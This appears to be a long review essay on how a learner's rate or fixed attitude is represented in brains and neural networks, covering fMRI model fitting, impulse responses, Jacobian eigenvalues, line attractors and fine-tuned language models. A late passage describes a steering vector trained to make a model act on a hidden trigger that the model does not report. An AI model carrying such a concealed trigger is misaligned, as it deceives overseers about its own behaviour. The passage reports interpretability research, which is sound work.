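Brains have anatomical landmarks, so researchers can at least compare the same region in different people, but people differ in how they use a region. *Brain activation during cognitive control tasks differs substantially between people* reports that patterns of activity were more similar within a person than between people, even after the researchers controlled for anatomy. In *Idiosyncratic Relation Between Human Brain Activity and Behavior*, Nakuci (2022) used a computational model to estimate what determines how brain activity relates to behaviour, and found that factors within the person had about six times the effect of group factors.

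*Interpreting and Utilising Intersubject Variability in Brain Function* (Seghier and Price, 2018) describes each person as embodying "a particular parameterisation" of the brain as a system. If a learning rate is a parameter in this sense, then a fast learner and a slow learner are two differently built systems, and there may be no single place in the brain where one has more of something than the other.

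The problem of matching units mostly disappears when the agents are versions of one network. A network that receives its risk setting as an input has the same units in every episode. If copies of a network are trained a little further, most of their units will probably keep the same roles.

### What the learning rate does to the estimates

Suppose a researcher has solved the matching problem and can record the value estimate V in every agent. The learning rate affects how V changes over time, but V doesn't encode the rate.

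Let the outcomes r be independent of one another, with variance S. After many plays, the variance of V settles at some value v, which is the same before and after each play. Because the new estimate is (1 − a)V + ar, and r is independent of V,

v = (1 − a)²v + a²S

Solving for v gives

v = aS / (2 − a)

The correlation between one estimate and the next is 1 − a. The average of V is the average outcome, whatever the learning rate. For a machine that pays 1 half the time, S is 0.25, and two learners compare as follows:

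| | a = 0.1 | a = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Variance of the estimate | 0.053S | 0.25S |
| Standard deviation of the estimate | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Correlation between successive estimates | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Variance of the prediction error | 1.05S | 1.25S |

Researchers often search a network with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations fitted to predict some quantity. A probe trained to predict the learning rate from V at single moments will fail, because V averages 0.5 in both learners and the best weight on it is therefore zero. With equal numbers of moments from each learner, the probe will always output 0.25, the average of the two rates.

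A more flexible probe would do better, because extreme estimates are more common in the fast learner. Starting from 0.5, the fast learner needs five wins in a row to get above 0.95, while the slow learner needs 22. An estimate of 0.95 is therefore strong evidence of the higher rate, but an estimate near 0.5 is much less informative.

A probe given the spread of V over many plays can recover the rate almost exactly. Rearranging the formula for v gives a = 2v / (S + v), which is 0.1 for the slow learner and 0.4 for the fast one. The researcher could also get the rate by subtracting the correlation between successive estimates from one.

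The success of this probe doesn't show that the network encodes its learning rate. The researcher stored hundreds of estimates and calculated their variance, but the network may have no stage that does anything similar. If later stages only use V to choose a machine, the information about the rate has no effect on behaviour.

The failure of the linear probe doesn't settle the matter either. The network might have an unrecorded unit whose activity stays at 0.1 in the slow learner and 0.4 in the fast one. A linear probe on that unit would be perfect at every moment, even if someone cut all the unit's outgoing connections so that it no longer affected learning.

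Probes can also succeed simply because of when the recording was made. Suppose both learners start with an estimate of 0 for a machine that pays out 80% of the time. After five plays, the average estimate is 0.33 for the slow learner and 0.74 for the fast one. A linear probe on V would then do well at telling the learners apart, although V is still only an estimate of the machine's value.

The learning rate leaves similar traces elsewhere. A fast learner makes larger prediction errors on average, so any unit that responds to surprise will be more active in that learner. The fast learner's estimates also fluctuate more, so it may switch between machines more often, and units involved in switching will then differ too. A researcher who compares enough agents could find many units whose activity correlates with the learning rate, even though none of them sets it.

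### The learning rate in brain scans

These traces can be faint. Wilson and Niv (2015), in *Is Model Fitting Necessary for Model-Based fMRI?*, asked how much the fitted learning rate matters to studies that look for values and prediction errors in the brain. Researchers compute these quantities from a model fitted to each person's choices, so a wrong learning rate makes them wrong too.

But those quantities turn out to be very similar to the right ones. For independent rewards, the values that two learning rates a and b produce from the same outcomes have a correlation of

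√[ab(2 − a)(2 − b)] / (a + b − ab)

which is 0.76 for rates of 0.1 and 0.4. The correlation between their prediction errors is

(a + b)√[(2 − a)(2 − b)] / [2(a + b − ab)]

or 0.95 for the same two rates. The second correlation never falls below about 0.7, even when one rate is close to 0 and the other is 1. The reason is that the prediction error is r − V, and both learners see the same r. With a learning rate close to 0, V hardly moves, and the prediction error is just the reward minus a constant.

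Wilson and Niv tested this on brain scans of the 16 participants in a study by Niv and colleagues, who had chosen between sure and risky slot machines. They tried learning rates from 0.01 to 1 in steps of 0.01. For most participants, the log likelihood of the activity in the nucleus accumbens differed by less than 2 between the best and worst rates, a difference statisticians regard as barely worth mentioning.

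In a second data set, the learning rate mattered more. Sixteen people made two blocks of 150 choices among four options with payouts that drifted over time. Wilson and Niv analysed part of the prefrontal cortex, where the signal was much stronger relative to the noise. The learning rate that best explained the activity was 0.36 on average. The assumed rate also affected what the region appeared to do, because its activity correlated significantly with prediction errors at low rates and with values at higher rates.

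An analysis that assumes a badly wrong learning rate will usually still find the region where the brain processes prediction errors. This tolerance makes it hard to estimate the rate itself from brain activity, though stronger signals, more trials and better-chosen payouts make the analysis more sensitive.

A study can estimate a learning rate from brain activity without finding a signal for the rate itself. *Cortical and Hippocampal Correlates of Deliberation during Model-Based Decisions for Rewards* describes a method that uses two predictors. The first is the quantity of interest, such as a prediction error, computed with a mid-range learning rate. The second is the derivative of that quantity with respect to the rate, which indicates how each trial's value would change if the rate were slightly higher. Suppose the mid-range rate is 0.25, and the brain signal has a weight of 2 on the first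 predictor and 0.2 on the second. The second weight is a tenth of the first, so the signal looks like one from a learner with a rate of about 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35. The researcher infers this rate from how a prediction error signal varies over many trials, much as the rate could be inferred from the spread of V in the worked example.

### Comparing the brains of fast and slow learners

Katahira and Toyama (2021) showed in *Revisiting the importance of model fitting for model-based fMRI*, a reply to Wilson and Niv, that small errors matter more when researchers compare people. They simulated 20 patients with a learning rate of 0.2 and 20 healthy people with a rate of 0.4. In both groups, a hypothetical brain signal responded equally strongly to prediction errors. They then analysed everyone with a rate of 0.3, because several psychiatric studies had used one rate for all participants.

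The patients' response to prediction errors appeared significantly weaker, by 0.68 standard deviations. According to Katahira and Toyama's formulas, this analysis should on average make the response look 0.97 times its true size in the patients and 1.03 times in the healthy group. When they entered the reward and the expected value as separate predictors, the distortion was much larger for the response to expected value, which appeared about 0.77 and 1.17 times its true size. Running more trials reduces the noise but doesn't remove the bias.

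A difference in how fast people learn can look like a difference in how strongly their brains respond. Using each person's own learning rate would remove this bias only if the model is otherwise correct. In another simulation, the two groups differed only in how quickly they forgot the value of the option they hadn't chosen, and a model without forgetting again produced a spurious difference in brain response between the groups. Katahira and Toyama note that Kumar and colleagues found a reduced response to reward prediction errors in people with depression even when they fitted learning rates individually. A wrong learning rate can't fully explain that result, so unmodelled forgetting remains a possible explanation.

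Different brains may also represent value on different scales. Lebreton and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing inter-individual differences with task-related functional neuroimaging*, compared two hypotheses about how the brain signal relates to a behavioural variable such as value. Under the first, people whose values range more widely have signals that range proportionally more widely. Under the second, each brain normalises the variable, so the signal covers a similar range in everyone. They proved that the two hypotheses lead to opposite correlations between brain and behaviour across people. In four brain-imaging studies, normalisation better described how the prefrontal cortex represents value.

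Of the two learners, with rates of 0.1 and 0.4, the fast one has estimates with a standard deviation about 2.2 times as large. If the brain signal equals V, regressing it on V gives a slope of 1 for both learners. If the researcher first standardises V, so that it has a standard deviation of 1 in each learner, the slope is 2.2 times as steep for the fast one. If each brain instead normalises its signal, the standardised analysis gives equal slopes, and the raw analysis gives a slope 2.2 times as steep for the slow learner. The learning rate can therefore correlate positively, negatively or not at all with the strength of the value signal, depending on how the brain scales the signal and whether the researcher standardises V.

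After normalisation, the probe that used the spread of V would also fail, since the spread would be the same in both learners. But the correlations between successive estimates would still be 0.9 and 0.6, because rescaling a series doesn't affect them.

### Errors in the fitted learning rate

Comparing agents also requires a learning rate for each one, which researchers usually have to estimate from choices. This estimate can trade off against the estimate of choice randomness.

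Suppose two learners choose between machines A and B with the softmax formula, and both start with estimates of 0. One has a learning rate of 0.1 and a β of 10. The other has a learning rate of 0.4 and a β of 2.5, so it learns faster but chooses more randomly. After a single win on A, the value difference is 0.1 for the first learner and 0.4 for the second. Multiplying by β makes both differences 1, so both learners choose A with probability 0.73. After a second win, the probabilities are 0.87 and 0.83, and it would take a great many choices to tell the learners apart. After ten wins, the probabilities are 0.999 and 0.92, and telling them apart is easier.

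More generally, an outcome affects later choices through the product βa(1 − a)ⁿ, where n is the number of times the learner has played the machine since. The two learners have the same βa, so they differ only in how quickly the influence of old outcomes fades. If a session is short, a fit that underestimates the learning rate can make up for much of the error by overestimating β, so across people the errors in the two estimates will tend to have opposite signs. A brain region whose activity depends on choice randomness could then correlate with the fitted learning rate even if everyone's true rate were the same.

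More choices can reduce this problem, but they can't separate β from the scale of a person's values, which depends on how much the person cares about the reward. Van Maanen and Miletić (2020) point out in *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models* that a brain measure that correlates with β may therefore be related to reward sensitivity instead. The learning rate doesn't have this particular ambiguity, because doubling the scale of the values doesn't change how quickly old outcomes lose their influence.

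Errors in the fitted rate also make any true relationship look weaker. Halpern and Gureckis explain that the correlation a researcher observes is the true correlation multiplied by the correlation between the estimates and the true rates. If a brain measure correlates at 0.5 with the true learning rate, and the estimates correlate at 0.6 with that rate, the expected correlation is 0.3. With 25 participants, an observed correlation of 0.3 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.6, so the researcher couldn't rule out no relationship.

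Artificial agents make this part easier, because researchers can collect as many choices as they like and repeat the same sequence of outcomes exactly. But researchers still have to match units between networks and separate whatever sets the learning rate from everything the rate affects.

### When the question makes sense

All these difficulties concern the method of searching and leave open whether there is anything to find. In some systems there is, and searching for the parameter there is not a category error. For example, a gate with a fixed bias carries the parameter in its activity, and a steady, or "tonic", level of a neuromodulator could carry it in a brain.

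The visitor to Oxford could likewise sensibly ask which building holds the university's founding documents. They might be in a particular library or spread over several buildings, or there might never have been any. He would have to find out, and a wrong guess wouldn't be a category mistake.

"Some unit's activity scales the prediction error by 0.2" is a claim of this kind. It is false of the leaky unit and true of the gated network with a fixed bias. For most brains and most trained networks, nobody knows whether it is true. Correlations within one agent can't show whether it is, because the gate's activity is constant, and so is the activity of any unit that does nothing. A researcher could find out by changing the unit's activity and checking whether the size of the update changes.

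Someone makes the mistake Ryle described when they infer from "this agent has a learning rate of 0.2" that one of its units must have that rate as its activity. The first statement describes how the agent's estimates change, and a weight, a time constant or a whole pattern of connections can make it true. If someone knows all the leaky unit's weights and how they turn one activation into the next, asking which activation is the learning rate is like asking where the university is after seeing all the colleges.

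A researcher who finds no correlation between any unit and the learning rate also cannot conclude that the rate must be in the weights, because a unit that carried a fixed rate would show no correlation either. To conclude that no activation carries the rate, the researcher needs evidence about how the units affect the updates.

Sometimes the search fails simply because the agent has no single learning rate. Wilson and Niv note that behaviour may come from several processes with different parameter values, so the rate that best describes the choices need not match a process in any brain area. For example, the learner that averages a fast and a slow estimate might have a fitted rate of 0.25, although its two rates are 0.5 and 0.1. Looking for a unit, weight or time constant that corresponds to 0.25 is then an ordinary factual error about how the agent works.

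## Where should one look for a parameter that no activation carries?

Correlating a parameter with activity can't reveal it if it never varies. But a fixed learning rate determines how activity changes from one trial to the next, and a researcher can measure or interfere with those changes.

### One extra reward

Suppose two copies of the learner s ← 0.8s + 0.2r receive the same outcomes, except that on one trial only the first receives a payout of 1. Their estimates then differ by 0.2, and on the following trials by 0.16, 0.128 and 0.102. Engineers call such a series an impulse response. Each term is 0.8 times the one before. That ratio is the learner's retention, and one minus the ratio is its learning rate. The first term is a poor guide to the learning rate because it also depends on the input weight, which sets the scale of the estimates.

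A researcher can run an artificial network twice and subtract the activations. *Narrative event segmentation in the cortical reservoir* compares two copies of a recurrent network neuron by neuron, one of which receives a story in scrambled form. According to the paper, combinations of recurrent connections can give parts of such a network different effective time constants, even though its leaky neurons have a set leak rate.

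An animal goes through each trial only once, and a lucky win changes what it chooses next. Researchers therefore estimate the impulse response by regressing each choice on earlier outcomes, as Hattori and colleagues did for every training session of their mice. For a softmax learner with a learning rate of 0.2 and a β of 5, a win adds 1 to the log odds of choosing the same machine again. The effect shrinks to 0.8 after one more play of that machine and to 0.64 after two.

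The ratio between successive terms of an impulse response isn't always constant. If an agent averages a fast estimate (with a learning rate of 0.5) and a slow one (0.1), its impulse response begins 0.30, 0.17, 0.10. The ratio is about 0.57 at first and about 0.9 ten trials later, which would show that the agent has no single learning rate.

Something similar may happen in the brain. *Exponential history integration with diverse temporal scales in retrosplenial cortex* describes neurons in which the trace of a rewarded choice fades exponentially, at a speed that varies from neuron to neuron. In one neuron it faded quickly, while in another from the same recording it was still visible five trials later. The paper suggests that a mixture of such neurons could produce forgetting that is fast at first and then slow. The decay in one neuron therefore need not match the decay in the animal's choices.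 *Intrinsic persistent firing in CA1 encodes elapsed time across behaviorally relevant scales* reports exponentially fading activity with a range of time constants in the hippocampus, and attributes it to the cells themselves rather than to the connections between them.

An impulse response measures the rate but doesn't show where in the network it is set, because a leaky unit, a hundred weakly connected units and a gate fixed at 0.2 would all produce the series 0.2, 0.16, 0.128.

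### Eigenvalues of a trained network

In an artificial network, a researcher also has the weights and can calculate retention from them. For a linear network, this requires only the eigenvalues of the recurrent weights. Most trained networks are nonlinear, so the effect of a weight depends on the current activations. Near a state where the network is at rest, however, a nonlinear network behaves almost like a linear one.

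Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, built a general method on this fact. They freeze the weights, hold the input steady and search for fixed points, which are states where the activity stops changing. If F(x) is the speed and direction in which the activity moves from state x, the search minimises

q(x) = ½|F(x)|²

which is zero only at a fixed point. The search starts from many states that the network passed through while doing its task. It can also end at a "slow point", where q is small but not zero. Slow points are useful too, provided the remaining drift is negligible on the time scale of the task.

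At each of these points, the researcher calculates the Jacobian, a table with one row and one column per unit. The entry in row i and column j is the change in unit i at the next step divided by the small change in unit j now that causes it. (Sussillo and Barak work in continuous time, where the entries are rates of change.) For the single leaky unit the Jacobian is 0.8, and for the two-unit network it is the table of recurrent weights. Each eigenvector of the Jacobian is a pattern of disturbance, and its eigenvalue is the fraction that remains after one step. If a trial lasts ten steps, a retention of 0.8 per trial corresponds to an eigenvalue of about 0.978.

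Sussillo and Barak tried the method on a network of 1,000 units trained to remember three bits, each of which a brief input pulse could flip. Searching from 600 starting states, they found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of bits. Most of the others were saddles, which attract activity from almost every direction and repel it along one. As they increased the size of a pulse, the activity moved closer to a saddle and then crossed over to a new memory, a mechanism that nobody had designed into the network.

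Another of their networks, with 200 units, produced a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies. For every frequency, they found a fixed point in the middle of the oscillation. The eigenvalues there were complex, and their imaginary part, which measures how fast a disturbance rotates, closely matched the frequency of the wave. A constant of the network's behaviour was thus visible in its dynamics. An activation also carried this constant, because a steady input set the frequency, but the calculation would work equally well for a frequency that training had built into the weights.

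A network of 48 units has 48 eigenvalues, and most of them may have nothing to do with learning from rewards. The relevant eigenvalue belongs to a pattern of activity that is changed by rewards and that affects choices. To find it, the researcher also needs to know how inputs affect the activity. *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (2024) calls the matrix of these effects the input Jacobian, and the matrix that describes how activity carries over from one step to the next the recurrent Jacobian. In the leaky unit, the input Jacobian is 0.2 and the recurrent Jacobian is 0.8.

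Eigenvalues don't depend on how the units are numbered. Two networks that learn at a rate of 0.2 can both have the eigenvalue 0.8 even if no unit in one corresponds to any unit in the other. Comparing eigenvalues therefore avoids the need to match units, which hampers single-unit comparisons across networks.

The mathematical justification has a gap, though. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) says the method relies on the Hartman–Grobman theorem, by which a nonlinear system near a fixed point behaves qualitatively like its linear approximation. The theorem excludes cases where a disturbance neither grows nor shrinks, such as an ideal line attractor. The paper adds that this has not been a major problem in practice. For example, *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*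 (2019) used the method to find approximate line attractors in networks that judge whether a review is positive.

### Pushing the activity and changing the weights

Interventions can help locate the learning rate. Suppose that on a single trial a researcher adds 0.2 to the activation s, which updates by the rule s ← 0.8s + 0.2r. The increase fades as the effect of the extra reward did, halving about every 3.1 trials. Each new reward still has the same effect as before, so the researcher has changed the estimate but not the learning rate.

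Suppose the researcher raises the recurrent weight from 0.8 to 0.9 and leaves the input weight at 0.2. The effect of a payout then takes about 6.6 trials to halve, so the learner forgets more slowly. But if the machine always pays, the activation settles at 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, twice its previous resting level. From 0.5, a payout raises it to 0.65, and a loss lowers it to 0.45. Someone who still treated the activation as an estimate between 0 and 1 would infer a learning rate of 0.3 for wins and 0.1 for losses.

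To change only the learning rate, the researcher must also reduce the input weight to 0.1. A payout then raises a value of 0.5 to 0.55, a loss lowers it to 0.45, and the resting level is 1 again. Without this correction, a psychologist who fitted a softmax model to many of the learner's choices would find that the learning rate had halved and β had doubled.

If a gate carries the rate, a push on the gate's activity changes the rate, although the estimate doesn't move until the next outcome arrives. The four main possibilities therefore lead to different predictions:

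| Where the rate is held | A brief push on the activity that carries the estimate | Cutting the connections between units | What changes the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A unit's activity, such as a gate | Fades at the old rate | Alters learning if it disconnects the gate | A push on the gate |
| The time constant of one unit | Fades at the old rate | Leaves the decay as it was | A change to that time constant |
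| Connections among many units | Fades at the old rate along the stored pattern and faster in other directions | Makes activity decay at the units' own speed | A change to the recurrent weights |
| Plastic synapses | Fades within a trial, after which the estimate returns | Removes the stored estimate | A change in how strongly synapses respond to errors |

These are predictions for simple circuits, and a brain may combine several of the mechanisms.

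Researchers have tried this push in mice, although in a circuit that stores an aggressive state rather than the value of an option. *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* fitted a dynamical model to neural recordings and found a leaky line attractor, but noted that a definitive test would require disturbing the neurons. Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) disturbed them in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, using mice that had just watched other mice fight. The fitted model had a slow dimension, along the line, and a fast one. In each mouse, they used light to activate five neurons that contributed strongly to the slow dimension, for two seconds at a time, 20 seconds apart.

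Each pulse moved the activity further along the line, and much of that shift remained when the next pulse came, though the gains levelled off after the third. When the researchers instead activated five neurons from the fast dimension, the activity left the line briefly and returned to about where it had been. *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* reports a similar return after researchers briefly inhibited neurons in female mice. *Cell-type-specific population dynamics of diverse reward computations* derives the same contrast from a fitted model of a circuit that tracks rewards. A push in a random direction should leave almost no lasting change, but a reward should leave one because its input lines up with the attractor.

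Vinograd and colleagues also investigated what sets the speed of the decay. They activated single neurons and measured how much the other neurons of the slow dimension responded, to estimate how strongly these neurons were connected. Across eight mice, connection strength accounted for 87% of the variance in the decay time constant, but only 1% of the variance in how fast the activity rose. The sample is small, and the result is only a correlation because nobody altered the connections. Still, the decay correlated with connection strength rather than with a steady level of activity, as one would expect if the connections set the rate.

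Their simulations suggest that connections are only part of the explanation. The decay took roughly 50 to 200 seconds. Simulated networks with ordinary fast synapses could not reproduce it with as many connections as the experiments had indicated, but networks with slow synapses (a time constant of about 20 seconds) and strong inhibition could. If this is right, the decay rate depends on both the pattern of connections and a chemical constant of the synapses.

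The closest evidence on learning from rewards comes from Hattori and colleagues, who blocked plasticity in the orbitofrontal cortex of expert mice. The mice could still learn from trial to trial, although inactivating the region impaired this learning. Their learning without plasticity counts against the "plastic synapses" row of the table for this region, at least for the form of plasticity that was blocked, but it doesn't distinguish between the other three rows.

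### Tiny networks fitted to animals' choices

Researchers who have only an animal's choices can fit a small network to them and analyse the network instead. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) did this in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* for six reward-learning tasks, three with animals and three with people. The best networks for the animals had one to four gated units and predicted held-out choices better than any of the more than 30 standard models tested, including models that assume ideal inference. Networks of 5 to 20 units fit people's choices best.

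With one or two units, these networks have 40 to 80 adjustable parameters, compared with 2 to 10 in standard models, and they needed 500 to 3,000 trials per animal to outperform those models. To use shorter data sets, Ji-An and colleagues first trained a large network on many individuals, then trained a tiny network to imitate its predictions for one of them. For a representative mouse, this reduced the number of trials needed from 3,000 to 350.

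The state of a one-unit network comes down to a single number, L, the log odds of choosing option A over option B. Ji-An and colleagues plot the change in L on each trial against L itself, with a separate curve for each combination of choice and outcome. For a simple delta-rule learner, whose estimates for the two options mirror each other, each curve is a straight line:

ΔL = α(L* − L)

where L* is the level at which L would settle if the same choice and outcome kept recurring. The learning rate α is the steepness of the line.

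The network they fitted to a monkey's choices had curved lines, so its learning rate depended on the monkey's current preference. Ji-An and colleagues define the effective learning rate in such cases as the fraction of the distance to L* that the preference covers in one trial:

α(L) = −ΔL / (L − L*)

A single nonlinear unit can produce this effect. Let h ← tanh(0.8h + 0.2r), where tanh is an S-shaped function that keeps activations between −1 and 1. With a payout on every trial (r = 1), h settles at about 0.58. One payout covers 28% of the remaining distance when h starts at −0.58, 34% when it starts at 0, and 47% when it is close to 0.58. The weights stay the same throughout, and no unit signals the changing rate. The rate follows from the current estimate, h, and the shape of tanh.

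In this unit, retention and learning rate also no longer add up to one. If h is 0 when a payout arrives, a small push just before the payout keeps 77% of its size, which would suggest a learning rate of 0.23 rather than 0.34. The two measures match only near the resting level. A researcher who reports a rate from the Jacobian therefore has to specify the state and input it applies to.

Ji-An and colleagues also found behaviour that standard models lack. In a two-unit network fitted to one monkey's choices, the value of an option that had just gone unrewarded drifted towards the value of the other option rather than towards zero. When they added this rule to a standard model, it predicted the monkey's choices almost as well as the network did. For networks with more units, they regressed the change in each preference on all the current preferences, which gave a table of coefficients resembling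 a Jacobian.

Ji-An and colleagues applied the same approach to a gated network of 48 units they had trained to earn rewards. Its updates looked much like those of a Bayesian agent with one changing variable. But a single value of L could be followed by a range of changes in L, which they attribute to how the network represents its input history. The two-histories argument requires this kind of comparison, and the result indicates that the activations held more than the current preference.

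A tiny network fitted to a monkey's choices models those choices, not the monkey's neurons. It can show that the monkey's learning rate depends on its preference, but not where in the brain the rate comes from. Because the network's units are gated, part of the rate is a signal inside the model, whether or not the monkey's brain contains such a signal.

### Taking the weights apart

If a rate is in the connections of a large network, a researcher may want to know which connections matter. Most methods for interpreting artificial networks search the activations for meaningful patterns. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) reports the argument that, if training writes mechanisms into the weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them.

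The usual approach is to write each table of weights as a sum of simple components. A component responds to one pattern v in the incoming activations and adds another pattern u to the output. In the version described in *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), it contributes

g × (strength of v in the input) × u

where g depends on the context and is zero when the component plays no part. The recurrent weights of the two-unit network, for instance, are the sum of a component that retains 80% of whatever the units have in common and one that retains 20% of their difference.

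*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposed an early method of this kind, which required a great deal of memory because each component was as large as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) proposed one that needed less. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues decomposed a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their components must add up to the original weights, and each must be simple. As few as possible should be necessary for any given input, and removing the rest, wholly or partly, should not affect the output. To check this, they search for the combination of removals that changes the output most.

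Bushnaq and colleagues used the components to trace how the model closes brackets and chooses between possessive pronouns such as "his" and "her". They also edited the weights by hand to change how it predicts emotions. This edit is the weight-change half of the paired test, applied to a mechanism they had already located. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reduces the work involved by recovering only the mechanisms that process a chosen set of data.

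None of these applications was a search for a learning rate or a risk attitude, and the method may not suit such a search. It separates mechanisms by finding which inputs need them, but a constant learning rate is used on every trial. The rate may also be a product of several tables of weights, as the step size is in von Oswald and colleagues' transformers, whereas each simple component belongs to one table. Bushnaq and colleagues have a procedure for grouping components across tables, but they rarely needed it for their analyses.

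Even a complete decomposition would explain only the network it came from, because many patterns of weights give the same rate. In a linear network, a researcher can replace the units with almost any set of mixtures of them, adjust all the weights to match, and get a network with the same eigenvalues and choices. In *Optogenetic perturbations reveal the dynamics of an oculomotor integrator*, Gonçalves, Arrenberg and colleagues (2014) found that a "plethora" of line-attractor models, with different balances of excitation and inhibition, can account for how a brain circuit holds the eyes still.

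*Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning* (2025) trained recurrent networks on the same decision task, some with rewards and others with the correct answers. Both kinds could reach high accuracy, but they developed different internal dynamics. A researcher who finds the weights that set how fast one network learns therefore can't expect to find the same weights in another network that learns at the same rate.

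## Can a fixed attitude of a language model show up in its activations?

Evidence from fine-tuned language models shows that at least some fixed dispositions are visible in a model's activations. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a narrow set of examples, after a model's main training has finished. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned language models to make consistently risky or cautious choices, and the models then described themselves as risky or cautious to match. Other researchers have since traced such self-descriptions to a nearly constant addition to a model's activations.

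The training contained no self-descriptions that the models could copy. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, describe it as a set of invented scenarios in which the model had to keep picking the risky option, or keep picking the safe one, without either being labelled as risky or safe. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, asked a model trained this way to say in one word whether it preferred risk or safety, and to rate its risk predisposition from 0 to 100.

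Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) note in *Self-Interpretability* that the conversation contained no cue to the new tendency either. They suggest that the models may have had some access to the tendency, or that the training that made them take risks may also have made them call themselves risk-takers.

### What low-rank fine-tuning adds to a layer

A common method of fine-tuning is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves the model's original weights alone and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. If a layer normally multiplies its incoming activations x by a table of weights W, then with an adapter its output is

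h = Wx + cBAx

where c is a constant that the researchers choose. The table A has r rows and the table B has r columns, and r, the rank, is much smaller than the dimensions of W. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 16 million weights, but an adapter of rank 1 for that layer has only 8,000.

At rank 1, A reduces the incoming activations to a single number, and the adapter adds B multiplied by that number. Suppose A = (0.5, 0.5) and B = (2, −1). For activations of (1, 1), the number is 1, so the adapter adds (2, −1). For activations of (3, 1), the number is 2, so it adds (4, −2). The length of the added vector depends on the text, but the vector always lies along the same line. An adapter of rank 64 has 64 independent directions and could add quite different vectors for different texts.

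### One direction for lotteries and for Trafalgar

Wang and colleagues used adapters of rank 64 on Gemma 3 12B. For the risk task, an adapter in a single layer worked as well as adapters in every layer if that layer was roughly between the 20th and the 30th. They then examined the vectors that the adapter in layer 22 added at the last 20 tokens of each of two texts, a training example and a passage about the battle of Trafalgar. This gave them 40 vectors and 780 pairs to compare.

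They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. Nearly all pairs had an absolute value close to 1. The adapter could have used 64 directions but used essentially one, even on text unrelated to risk.

The comparison used cosine similarity, which ignores length, and it also ignored the sign, so (2, −1) and (−2, 1) would count as a perfect match. The result therefore shows that the adapter pushes along one line, but which way it pushes along that line, and how hard, could vary.

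A further experiment suggests that any such variation matters little. Instead of the adapter, Wang and colleagues trained a single steering vector, a constant offset that they added to the layer's output at the last token before the answer. Models with this vector described their own risk attitude at least as accurately as models with the adapter.

They also looked at which words the adapter's average addition would favour if it went straight to the model's output. For the cautious model, the top ten included "cautious", "lowering" and words for reduction in several languages, but also "clarinet". Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, which they call fuzzy, is that the original model already represents concepts such as caution and uses them for many purposes, so training only has to find a vector that pushes towards the right concept.

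Bozoukov and colleagues reduced the adapter to rank 1 in one layer of a related model, Gemma-2-9B. They measured the proportion of answers in which the model described its training correctly. In the risk task this proportion was 1.00, the same as for a much larger adapter spread over all layers. It was also 1.00 when they replaced the adapter with its first principal component, the main direction of its additions, and when they trained a steering vector directly.

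A rank-1 adapter has only one direction by construction, so this result is informative only because a constant push did as well as one whose size depended on the text. Small differences between the methods would not show up at 1.00, the highest possible score. In a harder task, where training had taught a model to write insecure code, the three scores were 0.85, 0.76 and 0.87. All of these scores measure self-descriptions, not how well each vector reproduces the choices.

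The vectors do not seem to encode general self-knowledge. The vectors for risk were nearly at right angles to those for insecure code, and when Bozoukov and colleagues applied a vector from one task to the other, the scores were between 0.10 and 0.22.

### A constant that only a comparison reveals

Adding a fixed vector to a layer's output is equivalent to changing the layer's biases. An attitude set this way is stored in the weights, but it also appears in the activations each time the model runs. The gate with a fixed bias carried a learning rate in the same way.

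Suppose a unit has activations of 1.2, 0.4 and 2.0 on three prompts in the original model, and of 1.7, 0.9 and 2.5 in the fine-tuned one. Someone who studies only the fine-tuned model will find nothing unusual, because the offset is constant and so doesn't change how much the unit varies or how it correlates with any property of the prompts. Because the two models share their units, we can subtract the original activations from the fine-tuned ones, which gives 0.5 on all three prompts. The other way to reveal the offset is to intervene, for instance by subtracting 0.5 from the unit's activation and checking whether the model stops being cautious.

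A constant offset can still have effects that depend on the prompt. If the risky option is sometimes A and sometimes B, later layers have to combine the offset with information about which option is risky, because an offset that always favoured the letter A would not produce a consistent attitude to risk. Suppose a later layer multiplies an offset of 1 by g, which is 1 when A is risky and −1 when B is, and adds the product to the log odds of answering A. An otherwise indifferent model then answers A with probability 0.73 when A is risky and 0.27 when B is. A unit that carried this offset would encode the risk attitude in the full sense.

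Wang and colleagues trained a steering vector to make the model choose risky options when the prompt contained a certain trigger and safe ones when it did not. Although they added the same vector to every prompt, the model followed this rule almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. The vector apparently changes which earlier tokens the last token attends to, so that the last token picks up information from the trigger. When they restored the original model's attention queries (the vectors that determine what a token attends to) in every layer from the intervention onwards, the trigger stopped working. The model did not learn to report that it had such a trigger, whether it was trained with the steering vector or with an adapter.

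These experiments studied attitudes that researchers had just added to a finished model. When an attitude comes from the main training, researchers have no earlier version of the model without that attitude to subtract, so they must rely on interventions alone for evidence.

### Steering with the appeal of a gamble

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, looked for a vector that would change the risk-taking of Gemma-2-9B without fine-tuning. They first measured which gambles the model preferred. Each gamble paid $0, $50 or $100 with different probabilities. The model repeatedly chose between two gambles, and a new random gamble replaced the one it rejected. If the model prefers one gamble three times as strongly as another, it should choose it 75% of the time. Over 3,000 choices, the gambles it prefers most should stay longest, and the distribution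 of the gambles it kept gives a score for each one.

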